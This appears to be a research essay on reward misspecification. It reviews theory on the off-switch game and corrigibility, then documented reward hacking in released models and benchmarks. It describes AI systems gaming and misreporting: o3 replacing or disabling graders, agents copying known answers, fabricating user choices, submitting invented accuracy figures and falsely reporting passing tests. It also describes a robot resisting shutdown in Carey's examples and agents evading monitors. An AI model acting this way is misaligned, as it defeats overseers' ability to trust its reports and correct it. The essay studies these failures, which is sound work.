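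Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a worse failure, in which beliefs move away from the best candidate even though the prior gives it substantial weight. In their simplest experiment, half the data points have a random horizontal position and a height of zero plus noise. The other half lie exactly at the origin. The models are curves of varying complexity that all assume equal noise everywhere. The best candidate is a flat line at zero, which fits the points at the origin perfectly. Yet as the sample grew, the posterior favoured increasingly complex curves, which predicted badly. Standard Bayesian inference did very well when the noise was made equal everywhere, so they attribute the failure to the wrong assumption about noise.

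In a related set-up with one large model instead of many, Bayesian inference eventually found the best candidate, but it needed far more data than it would have with a correct model. Cross-validation and other common methods of model selection also had serious problems.

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to learn more slowly. They raise the likelihood in Bayes' rule to a power η, called the learning rate. At η = 1 this is the ordinary rule, and at η = 0 the data have no effect. In an example with 100 points, their method for choosing η from the data picked about 0.4 and gave good predictions. When the model was correct, the method did hardly worse than ordinary Bayesian inference. They acknowledge that whether such failures occur in real data needs further study.

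Slower learning helps someone find the best candidate among her hypotheses, but it can't add the true reward to them. In the toy case, setting η = 0.4 would widen the developer's interval after 10,000 grades from ±0.004 to about ±0.0065, but the interval would still be centred on 0.93.

### Uncertainty as a reason to accept correction

A developer might accept that the system's beliefs about the reward can be wrong, and rely on being able to switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that uncertainty about the reward gives a system a reason to let itself be switched off. In the paper's model, a robot can take an action worth U to a human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants to maximise U but, unlike the human, does not know its value.

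Suppose the robot thinks that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If it waits, a rational human allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the switch alone, because it gets useful information from the human's decision without giving anything up. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human this gain is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both U > 0 and U < 0.

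The gain from waiting disappears as the robot becomes certain. If it is sure that U is +10, waiting is worth no more than acting, and even a small chance that the human will press the switch by mistake makes waiting worse. With payoffs of +10 and −10, a robot inclined to act will wait only if it thinks the human is more likely to be right than it is. The human must be right more than 60 per cent of the time if the robot is 60 per cent confident that the action is good, and more than 95 per cent of the time if it is 95 per cent confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer its passenger an off switch.

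A designer could make the robot more deferential by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but this would also make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the loss grew with the number of actions the robot could choose among. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a compatible result for a human of limited rationality, finding that the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Its example assumes that the human and the robot share a prior, which it calls unlikely in real applications. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a misspecified model to later work.

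### Carey's counterexamples

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when the true reward is outside the robot's hypotheses. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot tries to maximise a reward that only the human knows. Here, that reward depends on a parameter θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot knows these odds and learns about θ from the human's instructions. It uses a formula to turn θ into rewards, but in 10 per cent of systems a programmer has made a sign error in the formula.

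The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. A robot with the sign error calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. Both exceed 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. A sign error with θ = 1 occurs in 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 per cent of cases and contributes −2.5 to the expected value. The other 95 per cent of cases contribute at most 1.9, because no outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative.

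Now suppose the human orders a shutdown, worth 0, after the robot has chosen the risky action but before the damage. The order makes no difference if the robot decides for itself whether to obey. By its own formula, carrying on is worth 2 or 54, so shutting down is worse under both values of θ. The robot knows that humans occasionally give random instructions, so it treats the order as a mistake. It is still uncertain about θ and still learns from the human, but nothing it can learn about θ would make it stop.

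Suppose instead that programmers hard-code the robot to shut down when told to. The human can then recommend the safe action first and order a shutdown if the robot ignores the recommendation. Working systems earn 1 and faulty ones earn 0, so the expected value is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

The hard-coded switch works only if the robot enters a state in which the human can use it. If there is a route around that state, a faulty robot takes it, because by its formula a shutdown would cost it reward. The loss of 2.5 then returns. Carey examines several repairs:

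- A large reward for shutting down makes the working robots shut down too, so the system is worth nothing.
- A reward equal to what the robot would have earned by carrying on from the button state removes its reason to resist there. It avoids the detour if the detour costs slightly more, but takes it if the detour pays slightly more, for example because it can reuse the button's parts.
- A reward that makes the robot exactly indifferent between shutting down and avoiding shutdown leaves its choice undefined. If it defers to the human whenever it is indifferent, it ends up deferring in every such choice and has little autonomy left.

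Carey chose the numbers to illustrate the point. Without a working shutdown, and if working robots always make the better choice, the game breaks even at a sign-error rate of about 5.9 per cent, so a developer with better quality control would gain on average. A sign error may seem crude, but tests where θ is 0 would not reveal it, because the faulty robot makes the right choice in those cases. Carey adds that a wrong prior or a wrong discount rate can cause similar problems. Although the examples don't show how often correction will fail, they refute the idea that uncertainty about the reward is enough to secure it, because the theorem requires the robot's beliefs about the reward to be correct given its evidence.

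Carey recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, in a system that has no incentive to remove or avoid the module and a slight incentive to keep it. The developer would then rely on one short piece of code instead of an entire prior and reward formula. Carey thought such a system was feasible but did not build one.

### Wider classes and more questions

An obvious reply is to enlarge the hypothesis class, which would work in Carey's game. Suppose the faulty robot gives a 10 per cent probability to the formula with the correct sign, and expects the human to choose at random between the two options once in 100 times. A shutdown order is very unlikely under the reversed formula, but the human would normally give one under the correct formula with θ = 1. By Bayes' rule, the order raises the probability that the formula is correct and θ = 1 from 5 to about 91 per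 cent, and the robot stops. A prior probability of about 0.6 per cent for the correct formula would have been enough to make it stop.

The calculation shows that a small allowance for error can achieve a lot if someone has anticipated the error. Carey objects that a system would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter to be safe in general. Exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, and approximations can contain their own mistakes. Cohen and Hutter's class of computable models is broad enough for nearly any purpose, but nobody can calculate with it.

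Some methods reduce the dependence on a single model without listing every alternative. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an estimator that learns policies from comparisons and converges on the right answer if either the model of people's preferences or the model of the reference policy is correct. The developer needs only one of the two models to be correct, although a single gap in her understanding could make both wrong.

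She can also ask people more questions. In the toy case, a single review of a narrow patch would reveal that it is worth less than a full fix. The difficulty is knowing what to ask. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains how *active learning* selects the most informative comparisons. For a reward that is linear in some features, the information from comparing two answers is

p(1 − p) × Δφ Δφᵀ,

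where p is the predicted probability that a person prefers the first answer and Δφ is the difference between the answers' features. If the features do not distinguish a full fix from a narrow patch, Δφ is 0, and so is the calculated value of asking. The method would never choose the comparison that matters most. Reviewing some patches at random avoids this blind spot, but may require many reviews to find a rare fault.

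A system can also misinterpret the answers. Carey considers a robot that obeys the human for a fixed number of steps, then acts independently only if its model has predicted the human's choices accurately. Suppose the human always chooses a good action over a bad one, but the robot's model represents the two as the same action. Its predictions look perfect, so it passes the check and then performs the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot passes by predicting when the human will use the off switch, and then ignores the switch once it acts independently.

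### Knowing the direction of the error

Stuart Armstrong offers a different reply in *All I know is Goodhart* (2019). A developer may know that maximising her proxy does harm without knowing what the proxy leaves out. Suppose the true reward is U, the proxy is V and the error is W = U − V. If every error is as likely as its opposite, the expected value of W is 0, so an agent that maximises expected true reward maximises V.

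Armstrong observes that people's actual uncertainty is lopsided. His example is a factory whose proxy counts straight pieces of metal, while its owner wants nails. The error is the number of nails minus the number of pieces. The opposite error would mean that the owner wants twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, which nobody wants. Someone who expects Goodhart's law to apply therefore believes that a default policy π₀ has a higher true return than the policy π_V that maximises the proxy. Writing E for the expected value under a policy, this means that

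E(W | π₀) − E(W | π_V) > E(V | π_V) − E(V | π₀).

The right-hand side is the gain in proxy reward from maximising the proxy, which cannot be negative. The agent discards every error W that violates the inequality, averages the rest and adds the average to V. A more capable agent makes a larger correction because it can gain more proxy reward.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Each policy's true return is its proxy return plus an error. The default policy has a proxy return of 0 and no error, the moderate policy has a proxy return of 6 and an error of +2 or −2, and the maximising policy has a proxy return of 10 and an error of +12 or −12. The errors are independent, and both signs are equally likely. Without further information, the agent picks the maximising policy, which has an expected true return of 10. If the agent knows that this policy is worse than the default, its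 error must be −12 and its true return −2, so the agent picks the moderate policy, which has an expected true return of 6.

A commenter on the post pointed out the weakness. If there is a fourth policy with a proxy return of 9.9 and its own independent error of +12 or −12, the agent has learned nothing about it, so it expects a return of 9.9 and chooses that policy. Knowing that one extreme is bad helps only if the agent also knows that similar extremes are bad in the same way, which requires some idea of the structure of the error.

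Another commenter showed that an agent may be unable to determine when to stop increasing its proxy, even if it knows a good deal about the structure of the problem. Suppose true utility is x + 2y, the proxy is x, and x starts at 2 while y has always been 10. Both draw on a common pool, so x + y cannot exceed 20. Raising x to 10 increases utility from 22 to 30, but raising it to 20 forces y down to 0 and reduces utility to 20. If the pool had been full at the start, any increase in x would have lowered utility. If the pool were unlimited, the agent should never stop. An agent that knows only that it has left out one linear term and faces one linear limit cannot tell which of these cases it is in.

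Armstrong did not claim that the correction is enough on its own, and replied that knowing a measure can fail in extreme circumstances is much better than knowing nothing. This seems right when a developer knows how her tests err on a whole kind of behaviour. If she knows that they tend to overrate patches unlike any that reviewers have seen, she can mark all such patches down without knowing what is wrong with each. Her error model then includes the direction of the error, and the correction fails where she is wrong about that direction.

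### A limit on optimisation

If a developer can neither complete her hypothesis class nor correct for what it omits, she can instead choose to optimise less. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. They first note that a trained model does not fully achieve its training objective, because its capacity is limited, the data are finite and the optimisation is incomplete. Finite data matter most of the three, because they change the objective that training pursues. The objective the developer specifies also differs from what she wants, because nobody can fully specify what they want.

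They then draw on *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* and later work, in which strong optimisation becomes useless and then harmful as the discrepancy's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's. They consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose systems, because the discrepancy can grow in any of the many directions the proxy leaves open. Nobody can locate the turning point in advance, so they conclude that developers need to limit optimisation, either by stopping training early or by restricting the model's capacity.

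The case for the two gaps is strong, but they do not both increase the danger. Incomplete optimisation leaves a model less adapted to a faulty proxy, and early stopping is a deliberate way to keep optimisation incomplete.

The claim about the default is less secure. The theorems cover particular families of distributions, and Maier and colleagues hold that nobody can know the tail of the discrepancy. The discrepancy can grow in many directions, but this does not show that it has a heavier tail than the goal. Some proxies have no tails at all. For example, if a coding agent's proxy is the share of tests it passes and the true reward also lies between 0 and 1, the discrepancy cannot exceed 1. Optimisation can still ruin such an agent's work, as the narrow patch shows, but a theorem about unbounded tails does not explain why.

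A developer who cannot locate the turning point also cannot tell whether a given limit comes before or after it, which makes the limit hard to set. The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues is principled because it derives the stopping point from a stated error, but it fails if that stated error is too small. Maier and colleagues propose leaving a safety margin but give no way to calculate its size.

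A developer with a trusted measure of the true reward could instead keep optimising until that measure begins to fall, then return to an earlier version of the model. Maier and colleagues reject this approach because they think a capable system might resist correction, leaving the developer unable to undo the damage. Their objection relies on *instrumental convergence*, the claim that systems with very different goals would all benefit from staying in operation and gaining resources. They cite formal results and controlled experiments that support the claim, as well as work that disputes it. If the claim is false for the developer's system, their argument supports pausing to check the true reward before optimising further. If it is true, the developer has to set a limit on optimisation before training starts, without knowing how much optimisation is dangerous.

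## Documented reward hacking in released models and their tests

Public reports describe language models that scored well on a proxy by doing things nobody wanted. Some come from developers who had to explain a bad release, some from evaluators who read through test runs, and some from researchers who built tasks with known loopholes. The important facts in each case are what the proxy was, which gap the model exploited, whether any stated uncertainty covered that gap, and how people found it.

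### Released products

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The proxy was a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this, combined with other changes, weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes sycophancy as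 answers that exploit quirks of human evaluators to look better without being better, which makes it a kind of reward hacking.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own. To illustrate how this can happen with invented numbers, suppose the primary signal takes 0.5 off the reward for a flattering answer, and each of two changes adds 0.3. Flattery still lowers the reward by 0.2 with either change alone, but raises it by 0.1 with both, so training begins to favour flattery.

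OpenAI had several checks, although it stated no error bound. Its offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. But the A/B test, like the new reward signal, mostly measured whether users liked the answers at the time. It therefore shared the signal's error, as the members of an ensemble of reward models can. Testing more users would have reduced the sampling error but not this shared error.

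Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable figures instead. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's published guidelines discourage it, but no test before release measured it. OpenAI calls its account of the causes an early assessment and does not report retraining the model without the new signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each change contributed.

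A second case is much less serious but better documented. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent. By GPT-5.4, the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was nearly 80 times as common per response there as elsewhere.

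The proxy was a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without creature words such as "goblin", and found that the reward tended to favour the answers with them in 76.2 per cent of the datasets it audited. The problem had not shown up as a drop in test scores. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar, and when OpenAI investigated its verbal habits, a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included.

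A sensible error bound might well have covered this mistake. One mention of a goblin does little harm, so a reward that slightly overvalues it makes each answer only slightly worse, consistent with the cap on regret from a uniform bound. But the cap applies only where the developer uses the reward. OpenAI rewarded the Nerdy style only under the Nerdy prompt, yet during training creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without that prompt. Some of the model's answers also went into the data for later fine-tuning. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 did.

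GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, as a stopgap. Willison (2026) reproduced the instruction, which also bans mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons unless they are clearly relevant to the user's query. For later training, OpenAI removed the faulty reward and filtered the data.

Both accounts come from a developer that chose to investigate its own product. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) instead looked for misbehaviour in 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, drawn from the public SWE-chat dataset and Transluce's own work. It measured *overselling*, which means giving the user a better picture of the work than the evidence supports, and *monitor evasion*, which means weakening tests or reviews without permission. In SWE-chat, 1.8 per cent of sessions contained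 severe overselling and 1.9 per cent contained severe monitor evasion. Between 1.9 and 3.7 per cent therefore contained at least one severe behaviour, depending on how far the two groups overlap.

A case was severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live. In one session, an agent asked the user questions through a faulty tool, which returned sixteen empty replies. The agent made up the user's choices and saved them in the project as decisions for other agents to follow. The user found out only by asking where the answers had come from.

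Transluce used one language model to judge the sessions and a second to argue against every severe verdict. The researchers tuned this process mainly to avoid false alarms among severe cases, so it may have missed some real ones. They also warn against comparing models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

Nobody outside the developers knows what reward these agents received in training. A grader that rewards work for looking finished would encourage both behaviours, but other causes might too. The study therefore shows how often agents behave in ways consistent with reward hacking, but not that a faulty reward caused the behaviour.

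### What evaluators found in tests

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a model under test receives no reward for its score. Evaluators use the score as a proxy for ability, and METR treats cheating as a sign of what earlier training rewarded.

METR tested OpenAI's o3 on tasks in software development and AI research. For one task, o3 had to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. Its program instead found the correct answer, which the grader had already calculated, and returned it. It also disabled a step that the grader needed to measure the running time. On another task, o3 redefined equality so that the grader's comparison always succeeded, and on a third it replaced the grader with a version that gave every answer full marks. METR had tried its tasks on people and AI agents beforehand to make them hard to cheat on, but had missed all three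 gaps.

The rate depended heavily on the task. An early version of o3 hacked in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of tasks. It hacked more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30 per cent. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests this may be because the model can read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though those tasks are also harder and METR ran them with different supporting software.

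METR then tested whether instructions would help. It added different sentences to the prompt for one task and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to hack, with 20 runs for each version. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results:

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
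| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The script will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With only 20 runs, the 95 per cent interval around the first figure extends from about 56 to 94 per cent. The differences between the rows could easily be chance, so the table does not show that asking for intended methods increased hacking. A plain instruction still fell far short of eliminating hacking on this task, since even 14 hacks in 20 runs gives an interval that starts at 46 per cent.

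o3 did not seem to misunderstand what people wanted either. METR showed the model one of its own plans to hack and asked ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, however, it reliably answered that its behaviour was acceptable. METR also notes that the Alzheimer's prompt was somewhat contrived, so o3 might behave differently if the stakes seemed real.

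These counts probably miss some cases. METR looked for hacks by inspecting suspiciously high scores and by having another model read the runs. As a check, it applied both methods to the same runs of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The reading model found four hacks and the inspection of high scores found three, with two in common, for a total of five. If the methods missed hacks independently of each other, the usual estimate of the true total would be 4 × 3/2 = 6. But both methods are likely to miss subtle hacks that barely raise the score, and the true total would then be higher.

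Evaluators also have to decide what counts as reward hacking. On one programming task, o3 often tried to read an answer file that did not exist. METR still counted this as reward hacking because training might have instilled the habit. On another task, models often used forbidden operations and scored very well. METR left that task out of its count because the models might have forgotten the rule.

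In many cases, the agent looks up the answer instead of tampering with the grader. Rogero reports a June 2026 audit by Cursor, which makes a code editor. An auditing model read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks. It judged that in 63 per cent of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. The proxy was whether the tests passed, so copied fixes also counted as successes.

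On that judgement, only 37 per cent of the successes are direct evidence that the model can solve such problems unaided. The model might also have solved the other 63 per cent unaided, since it may have looked up the answers only because that was quicker. Removing the shortcut and running the test again is a better way to find out. NIST, the United States standards agency, describes one such test in a 2025 discussion of cheating in AI evaluations. The company Scale AI caught models searching the web for the answers to benchmark questions. When it blocked the site that hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15 per cent.

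NIST adds that an evaluator does not need to determine whether the model understood that it was cheating. An unintended solution spoils the measurement either way, because the score no longer shows how well the model will do on real work. It also makes comparisons unfair to models that follow the intent of the instructions more closely.

The same problem can make a measure of ability almost meaningless. METR summarises a model's ability by its *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it estimated this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which according to Rogero cheated more often than any other public model tested with the same software. On one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. METR's estimate depended on how it scored such runs:

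| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40) |
| Leave out | about 71 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours |

All three rows use the same runs, but the second estimate is about 6 times the first and the third is about 24 times the first. Both lie well above the first interval. An interval of this kind accounts only for chance under one scoring rule, not for the effect of changing the rule.

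To see why the horizon moves so much, suppose the model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, of which three succeed honestly, three fail honestly and four involve cheating. The success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the evaluator drops those runs, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. This task length is then above the horizon, exactly at it, or below it, respectively. If the success rate changes slowly with task length, the length at which it crosses 50 per cent can shift by a large factor.

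None of the three rules measures how well the model could do without cheating. Counting cheating as failure gives too low a figure if the model could have solved some of those tasks properly. Leaving out the runs with cheating assumes that honest attempts at those tasks would have succeeded as often as the other runs did, which gives too high a figure if models cheat most on tasks they find hard. Counting cheating as success measures the ability to obtain a score by any means. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measure of the model's abilities.

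Tests in 2026 found similar behaviour in models from other developers. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to hack in about 80 per cent of METR's runs on an early version of a test called MirrorCode. Anthropic, which develops Claude, found that the same model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was facing and then looked for the answer key. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failures. When Qwen's developers blocked some commands that reach the code-hosting site GitHub, the Qwen agents tried others. In July, OpenAI models under test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests.

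### Controlled comparisons

Researchers can rarely identify the cause of a real incident, because the developer has usually changed many things at once. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on the same tasks, which included cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Every task had an honest solution but also loopholes that are common in public benchmarks, such as grading scripts that the agent can read. The benchmark separately records whether the final answer is right and whether the agent exploited a loophole.

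In one run, o3 had to extract records from a large log file. It found a precomputed list of the answers in a folder that the instructions did not mention, and copied it. The run counted as an exploit even though the answer was correct. In another run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small statistical model. It read the script that would check its submission and saw that the script never opened the model file. It then submitted invented accuracy figures and an empty model file.

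The table shows results for eight of the models. The harder versions of the tasks have the same opportunities for reward hacking but take more work to solve honestly, with larger files, tighter time limits and extra checks.

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate | Exploit rate on harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
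| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The most informative comparison is between the two DeepSeek models, which share their architecture and their initial training on text. The developers then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. The exploit rate was 0.6 per cent for V3 (interval 0.1 to 2.6) and 13.9 per cent for R1-Zero (interval 10.0 to 18.5). Thaman calls this strong evidence of an association, but not a clean test of reinforcement learning, because the whole later stage of training differed. R1-Zero also lacked the example answers from which V3 could learn good conduct. In all four companies' ranges, the model that relied more on reinforcement learning for reasoning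 had the higher exploit rate.

Rogero describes more direct evidence about training, from a study of o3 by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The researchers fine-tuned the model on statements about what its users and the grading program preferred, then tested it where those preferences conflicted. The model followed the grader's preferences increasingly often at later stages of its training.

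Thaman also hardened the set-up against exploits by checking each step, restricting access to files, protecting the grading code and rejecting malformed answers. Across all models, the exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. Better protection of the grading process had the largest effect of any single change, but the measures worked much better together. The result is encouraging for developers whose systems have weaknesses like those in the benchmark. Thaman expects diminishing returns as models become able to find subtler exploits.

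Exploits were also more common in longer chains of tasks, with a sharp rise at the fifth step. An agent can check its own output in the first four steps, but the grader checks the fifth against data the agent cannot see. Thaman attributes the rise to shortcuts becoming more attractive when an agent cannot confirm that its honest work will pass.

Each group of tasks had ten instances of six steps, so a single exploit would be 1.7 per cent of the steps in that group. The paper reports V3 rates of between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent in every group, which are too small to be simple shares of 60 steps. The breakdown by group therefore deserves little weight, though the overall gap between the two models is large enough to outweigh this discrepancy.

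The benchmark may also miss exploits. Thaman read 50 runs that the automatic rules had passed as clean and found no exploits. At 95 per cent confidence, that result is still compatible with exploits in nearly 6 per cent of such runs, which is about the average rate the rules caught. Thaman therefore describes the reported rates as lower bounds. Of the exploits by models that show their reasoning, 28 per cent had no explicit rationale, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning would probably miss them.

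For a real task, the evaluator has to infer what the designer wanted. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) avoids this by adapting small grid worlds from earlier safety research, whose designers wrote both a visible reward and a hidden one that measures what they intended. In one, the visible reward penalises a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden reward penalises it every time. GPT-5-mini scored 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden one. In another, the agent should water tomatoes but can also make them all appear watered. The same model scored 13.3 on the visible reward and 3.4 on the hidden one.

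Çağatan and Zhao then trained open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward. Before training, the models scored badly on both the visible and hidden rewards, with no gap comparable to the one after training. In the supervisor world, the largest model ended with a visible reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. In a grid version of the boat race, the two largest models stepped back and forth over one rewarded square, earning a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0.

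These two failures have different causes. In the boat race, completing laps would have earned about 50 on the visible reward, so the trained models were far from the best score even on that measure. They found a quick source of reward and never tried completing laps. Optimising the visible reward better would also have raised the hidden reward. In the supervisor world, using the shortcut when unsupervised does earn more visible reward, so better optimisation would not help. An error bound on the reward is therefore relevant to the second failure but has little bearing on the first.

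Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies, including feedback on individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves and a bonus for varied behaviour. None removed the problem. The exploration prompts delayed it, but the model settled on the shortcut after finding it.

The prompts in these experiments did not state the goal, so some low hidden scores may reflect confusion. When the researchers told one large Qwen model to complete laps, its hidden score in the boat race rose from −9.1 to 22.0. A related model that wrote out its reasoning scored 48.4 without that instruction. High hidden scores can also mislead. In a world that tests whether the agent accepts being switched off, the reasoning model scored well because it walked into the interruption square, which it had mistaken for an item to collect.

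### Failure as a trigger

Models hacked more on Thaman's harder tasks, and evaluators have often seen agents cheat after honest attempts failed. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) looked for a sign of this pattern in models' internal activity. The researchers had three open models write stories about everyday tasks that went well or badly, with no mention of cheating, and calculated the average difference in internal activity between the two kinds of story. They then tracked this "task badness" signal while the models worked on programming problems.

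Some of the problems had tests that contradicted each other, so a model could pass only by cheating. In the Qwen model, the signal rose over the ten turns before the model first tampered with a test and fell afterwards. Runs with and without cheating began to differ about five turns before the tampering. But no level of the signal marked a hack, since 73 per cent of the honest runs also reached the level at which others cheated. In a second model, GPT-OSS, the signal was high in failing runs whether or not they ended in cheating.

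To test whether the signal plays a causal role, the researchers subtracted it from Qwen's activity while the model worked. On one problem, subtracting a moderate amount cut the rate of cheating from 97 to 39 per cent, and the model made honest attempts for longer. Doubling the amount reduced cheating to 0, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed. A developer who measured only test tampering would have chosen the larger amount despite these false reports.

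The same unmodified model cheated in 97 per cent of runs on one impossible problem and 41 per cent of runs on another. Readers can learn little about a model from such a rate unless the task is reported too.

### Do abler models hack more?

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models hack more. Rogero lists four results. Cursor found that more capable models generally did, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of problems that cannot be solved honestly, showed the same general pattern, except in Claude models. SpecBench, which sets long programming tasks, found less hacking in more capable models. On its time-horizon tasks, METR recorded the highest rate of hacking in GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the newest models it had tested.

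In Thaman's results, ability is only weakly related to exploitation among the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks (88.5 and 87.9 per cent), but Claude Opus 4.5 exploited openings in 0 per cent of cases and o3 in 11.8 per cent. A model's training seems to matter more here than its ability. Çağatan and Zhao found the same failures in models of most sizes from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, though none of those models is large by current standards.

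Greater ability can also raise or lower the rate of reward hacking, because a more capable model solves more tasks honestly but finds more exploits when it gets stuck. Suppose a weak model gets stuck on 60 per cent of tasks and finds an exploit in 10 per cent of those, a stronger one gets stuck on 20 per cent and finds an exploit in half, and the strongest gets stuck on 5 per cent and finds an exploit in 90 per cent. If each model uses every exploit it finds, their rates are 6, 10 and 4.5 per cent. On a benchmark of impossible tasks, every model gets stuck every time, so the rate tends to rise with ability. The strongest model's rate will also go up again if an evaluator gives it harder tasks.

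The sources agree more closely that reward hacks have become more sophisticated. The boat could circle for power-ups without understanding its game, whereas o3 wrote a program that worked around the particular grader it faced. More sophisticated hacks make a model's work harder to check, even if the share of runs with a hack stays the same.

### What selective reporting does to the rates

A published case has passed through several filters. Someone had to examine the run, recognise the hack and decide to publish it. The reported rate is roughly

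(true rate) × (share detected) × (share published),

and the last two factors differ between developers by unknown amounts. Suppose one developer's model hacks in 1 per cent of sessions, and the developer detects half the cases and publishes them all. Another's hacks in 4 per cent, and the developer detects a tenth and publishes half of those. The reported rates are 0.5 and 0.2 per cent, so the more careful developer appears to have the worse model.

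*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a collection of cases from 2025, contains many examples from OpenAI and Anthropic but few from Google. It raises the question of whether Google's models hacked less or were tested less. It also includes a system that Sakana AI built to speed up programs for graphics processors. The system's programs reused memory that already held the right answer. Sakana AI had not noticed this, and the case is known only because independent researchers found it after the release.

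Selection can also make hacking look more common than it is. For its study of instructions, METR chose a task where o3 hacked in most runs, and benchmarks of impossible tasks deliberately create the conditions for cheating. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay based on personal experience, acknowledges a similar effect. Its author often has agents work unsupervised for long periods on very difficult tasks that are hard to check, and he thinks this makes misbehaviour more common and more visible than in typical use.

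The Transluce study is the best of these sources for estimating how often models misbehave in ordinary work, because it has a known number of sessions and did not start from known misbehaviour. However, its figures of nearly 2 per cent cover only severe cases that a language model could recognise in transcripts from one public dataset. People who share their sessions may also differ from those who don't.

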